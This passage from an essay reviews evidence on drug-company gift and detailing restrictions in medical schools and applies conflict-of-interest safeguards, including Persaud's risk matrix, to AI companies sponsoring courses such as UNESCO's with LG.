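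Some medical schools and hospitals have limited what drug companies can give to students and doctors, and when sales representatives can visit. Researchers have studied the effects of these limits with the same before-and-after method that Ash and colleagues used to study judges.

King, Essick and colleagues (2013), in *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, examined 14 American medical schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. They compared doctors who had studied under the restrictions with earlier graduates of the same schools. To allow for general trends, they also compared earlier and later graduates of 20 schools that adopted restrictions only in 2008, after both groups had left.

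In 2008 and 2009, a newly marketed stimulant made up 5.9% of stimulant prescriptions by doctors who had studied under gift restrictions, compared with 7.4% for earlier graduates of the same schools. At the comparison schools, the share was higher among later graduates (9.1%) than earlier ones (8.3%). The pattern was similar for a new antipsychotic, but there was no significant effect for a new antidepressant. The effect on stimulant prescribing was larger at schools that had restricted gifts since at least 2002, whose students had lived with the policy for longer. Many of the 14 schools with restrictions had adopted them because of state laws or military rules, so the results are less likely to reflect unusually sceptical schools.

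Epstein, Asch and Barry (2013), in *Effects of Conflict-of-Interest Policies in Psychiatry Residency on Antidepressant Prescribing*, studied 1,652 psychiatrists who finished their specialist training in 2001, before such policies, or in 2008. The later group prescribed heavily promoted antidepressants less often, whatever their programme's policy, but the difference was 4.3 percentage points larger at the strictest programmes than at the most lenient. Because programmes chose their own policies, the strictest ones may also have differed in other ways.

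The largest study is *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017). It compared 2,126 doctors at 19 academic medical centres that introduced policies on detailing (sales visits by drug representatives) with 24,593 similar doctors whose workplaces had no such policy. After the policies were introduced, the average market share of the drugs that representatives promoted fell by 1.67 percentage points, from 19.3%, and the share of other drugs rose by 0.84 points.

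Enforcement seems to have mattered. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that limited gifts, restricted representatives' access and had a way to enforce the rules. It changed significantly at only one of the eight centres that lacked at least one of these measures. Chance would produce such an uneven split about one time in fifty. People also need to know the rules that cover them. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest*, a review of such policies, reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their own institution's policy.

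*Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (Rea, 2017) reports that no centre in the 2017 study banned sales visits completely, and that the most common rule was a ban on meals and small gifts. Larkin told Rea that the study couldn't definitively prove that the policies caused the change. Still, modest rules appear to have had a measurable effect, which is more than the coin experiments found for disclosure. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, covers a study that directly compared gift restrictions with disclosure rules and found that gift restrictions slowed the uptake of new drugs more.

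These results support only part of the case for restricting AI companies. All three studies counted prescriptions, and none measured which risks doctors noticed. A ban on free lunches would not have changed any slide in the Toronto lectures, although the same policy might also have banned the free book. In AI teaching, the closest equivalent to a gift is probably a free software licence. A law school could refuse it and pay for the software, or teach with at least two competing products. Paying would protect its independence better, but schools that couldn't afford to would have to teach without current tools.

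### Pooled money, review and sceptical learners

Other safeguards have less evidence behind them. In a pooled fund, several companies contribute and someone else decides which courses to support. Persaud suggests a simpler version, in which someone other than the course organisers handles industry payments. Pooling works best when the sponsors are rivals. If Harvey and Legora both paid into a fund, whoever ran it would have little reason to favour either product. But pooling wouldn't protect against an interest they share, such as persuading law firms to use AI at all. The opioid manufacturers' consortium was also a pool, and its members all sold opioids. A pool also costs money to run, and companies may give less if they can't choose the course.

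Independent review can also fail. A committee reportedly reviewed the Toronto course every year without finding the problem. Reviewers can easily miss an omission when they start from the syllabus. Before seeing the material, a reviewer of a course on hiring software could instead list the questions a recruiter should ask a vendor, then check whether the course covers each one. This would take an expert's time, and the expert would have to repeat it often because AI courses change so fast.

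Schools can also teach students to be sceptical. Persaud cites a programme for medical students that combined a talk by a former drug company representative, a faculty debate and online lessons. Students became more sceptical about company involvement in teaching. This change in attitude doesn't show that they could spot what a lecture had left out. Lynette Reid, a bioethicist at Dalhousie University, told CMAJ that three hours of such teaching can't outweigh what students later see in practice.

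Students might do better with a few questions that need no prior knowledge, such as whether the lesson covered the option of not using the product, or whether any of its examples showed a failure by the sponsor. These questions take a few minutes of class time, though they may make students suspicious of a good teacher.

Another option is to compete with the companies' teaching. In academic detailing, educators visit doctors one at a time, as sales representatives do, but use only non-commercial sources. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, a systematic review, describes it as having been an effective way to encourage evidence-based prescribing since the 1980s. A public agency could similarly send advisers to employers about to buy hiring software. Somebody would have to pay the advisers, because they would have no product to sell.

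Finally, a school can limit the damage after an error. Persaud recommends that it identify the affected students, including those from earlier years, and tell them promptly. The school should also warn other institutions that may have the same problem, find out why nobody noticed sooner, and publish what it will change. Toronto took about three years to tell its former students. An online course can do this far more quickly because the platform can usually email everyone who enrolled. The course could also tell someone who learned the four-fifths rule in 2023 that the rule's standing has changed.

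Admitting a sponsor's influence on a course brings embarrassment and possibly a lawsuit. According to *Medical schools address conflict-of-interest* in Maclean's, Persaud faced calls to retract the case study, which another journal had dropped because of the threat of litigation.

### Persaud's decision aid

Applying every safeguard to every course would be expensive, so Persaud offers a way to decide which sessions need the most attention. An organiser first asks whether a conflict of interest is likely to influence teaching on the topic, then whether the session needs outside funding and whether qualified teachers without conflicts are available. The answers place the session in one of four categories.

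| | Topic unlikely to be influenced | Topic liable to be influenced |
|---|---|---|
| **No conflict of interest** | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| **Conflict of interest** | Moderate risk | High risk |

The Toronto lectures fall in the high-risk category. Opioids for chronic pain were a controversial treatment with a large market, the sponsors sold them, and the faculty had teachers without conflicts of interest. The organisers could have known all this before anyone prepared the lectures.

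Even strict conflict-of-interest policies would have allowed the Toronto series. Persaud looked at the ten American medical schools whose policies the American Medical Student Association had rated the strictest. All ten allowed companies to sponsor lectures, and allowed speakers who took money from the same companies.

Even Toronto's own reform may not have addressed the problem. Its February 2013 policy discourages faculty members from joining speakers' bureaus, according to CMAJ, but the pain lecturer came from outside the faculty. Rules for guest speakers matter even more in AI, where many guests work for companies.

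### What applies to AI companies now

Universities mostly rely on general rules about conflicts of interest. *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics?* (2025), a short overview from the University of Southern California, reports that Berkeley's computing division requires people to disclose conflicts and that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI asserts its independence from funders. But it found no standard framework across universities for checking whether corporate money has influenced curriculum changes. The US Department of Education's guidelines on AI are voluntary and don't address corporate influence on AI ethics programmes. Disclosure at Berkeley would help a student learn about a professor's grants, but it wouldn't determine whether a sponsor could comment on a syllabus.

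The federal courts' seminar policy requires a public report only when someone offers to pay a judge's expenses, so it would not cover the free online AI training that the National Center for State Courts developed with Thomson Reuters. The reporting duty also falls on federal judges, while the consortium mainly serves state courts. The policy made sense when the main worry was hospitality, but it leaves out free online training, which reaches far more judges than a paid trip and is the most common way for an AI company to reach a court.

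UNESCO's Recommendation partly protected its course with LG from the company's influence. LG could affect how the course presented the Recommendation's topics, but it would have had trouble removing one. The EU's AI literacy duty offers no such protection, because it doesn't restrict who writes the training.

### Applying the aid to the UNESCO and LG course

Most topics in the LG course are open to the sponsor's influence, because the course teaches people to assess the harms of the kind of AI model that LG develops. The module on proportionality, for example, covers when a use of AI goes too far.

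It is unclear whether UNESCO needed LG's support. Its course with Oxford suggests that it can offer a course without an AI company, but the partners haven't disclosed what the LG course cost.

The choice of teachers is the easiest part to judge. With so many applicants, UNESCO could very probably have found ten qualified people without ties to AI companies. It could also have chosen them itself, but it reportedly left that to LG.

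The course therefore falls in the high-risk category. UNESCO can use that rating to decide where to look first, but it doesn't measure the quality of the teaching, since the course listed more risks than the other two courses compared earlier. Persaud recommends close monitoring in high-risk cases where a conflict is unavoidable. UNESCO could start by choosing the teachers for the pilot in Korea and publishing LG's comments on the drafts. LG's engineers could still explain how they test a model, with someone else teaching when not to deploy one.

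The aid has two weaknesses when applied to AI. It treats a conflict as either present or absent, so a course that LG had only paid for would get the same rating as one that LG helped to plan. A version for AI ethics needs separate rows for commercial support and industry co-design. The aid would also rate almost every company-supported course on AI ethics as high risk, which doesn't help a university decide which of 20 courses to check first. But it rates the unsponsored Oxford course as a moderate risk because of its topic. That is reasonable, since university courses without a sponsor also have gaps.

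### Courses that would not exist without a sponsor

The strictest safeguard is to refuse company support, but that can mean having no course. Roger Strasser, dean of the Northern Ontario School of Medicine, circulated a draft policy that would have banned industry-sponsored education. He told Maclean's that several doctors on the faculty asked how they would then get their continuing medical education. The school, which opened in 2005, still had no final policy in late 2013. It was looking for ways to keep course funding separate from course content.

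Persaud doesn't accept that medical schools need sponsors' money. He told CMAJ that universities find the funds to hire philosophers to teach philosophy students, so they can pay for medical lecturers too. That is a good argument for a compulsory course at a large university, but it is less convincing for a small law school that can't afford the software or a state court with no training budget.

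Whether a sponsored course is better than none depends on what is wrong with it. Suppose a vendor's free lesson on hiring software would reach 1,000 recruiters, while a broader independent lesson could reach only 200. Refusing the vendor's lesson would leave 800 recruiters without one. If the vendor's lesson is accurate but doesn't cover whether an employer needs the tool, those 800 would still be better off with it, because they would learn to check for adverse impact. If it teaches them that a tool is fair when it passes the four-fifths test, they might be better off without it, just as the Toronto students would have been better off without a chart that listed oxycodone next to codeine.
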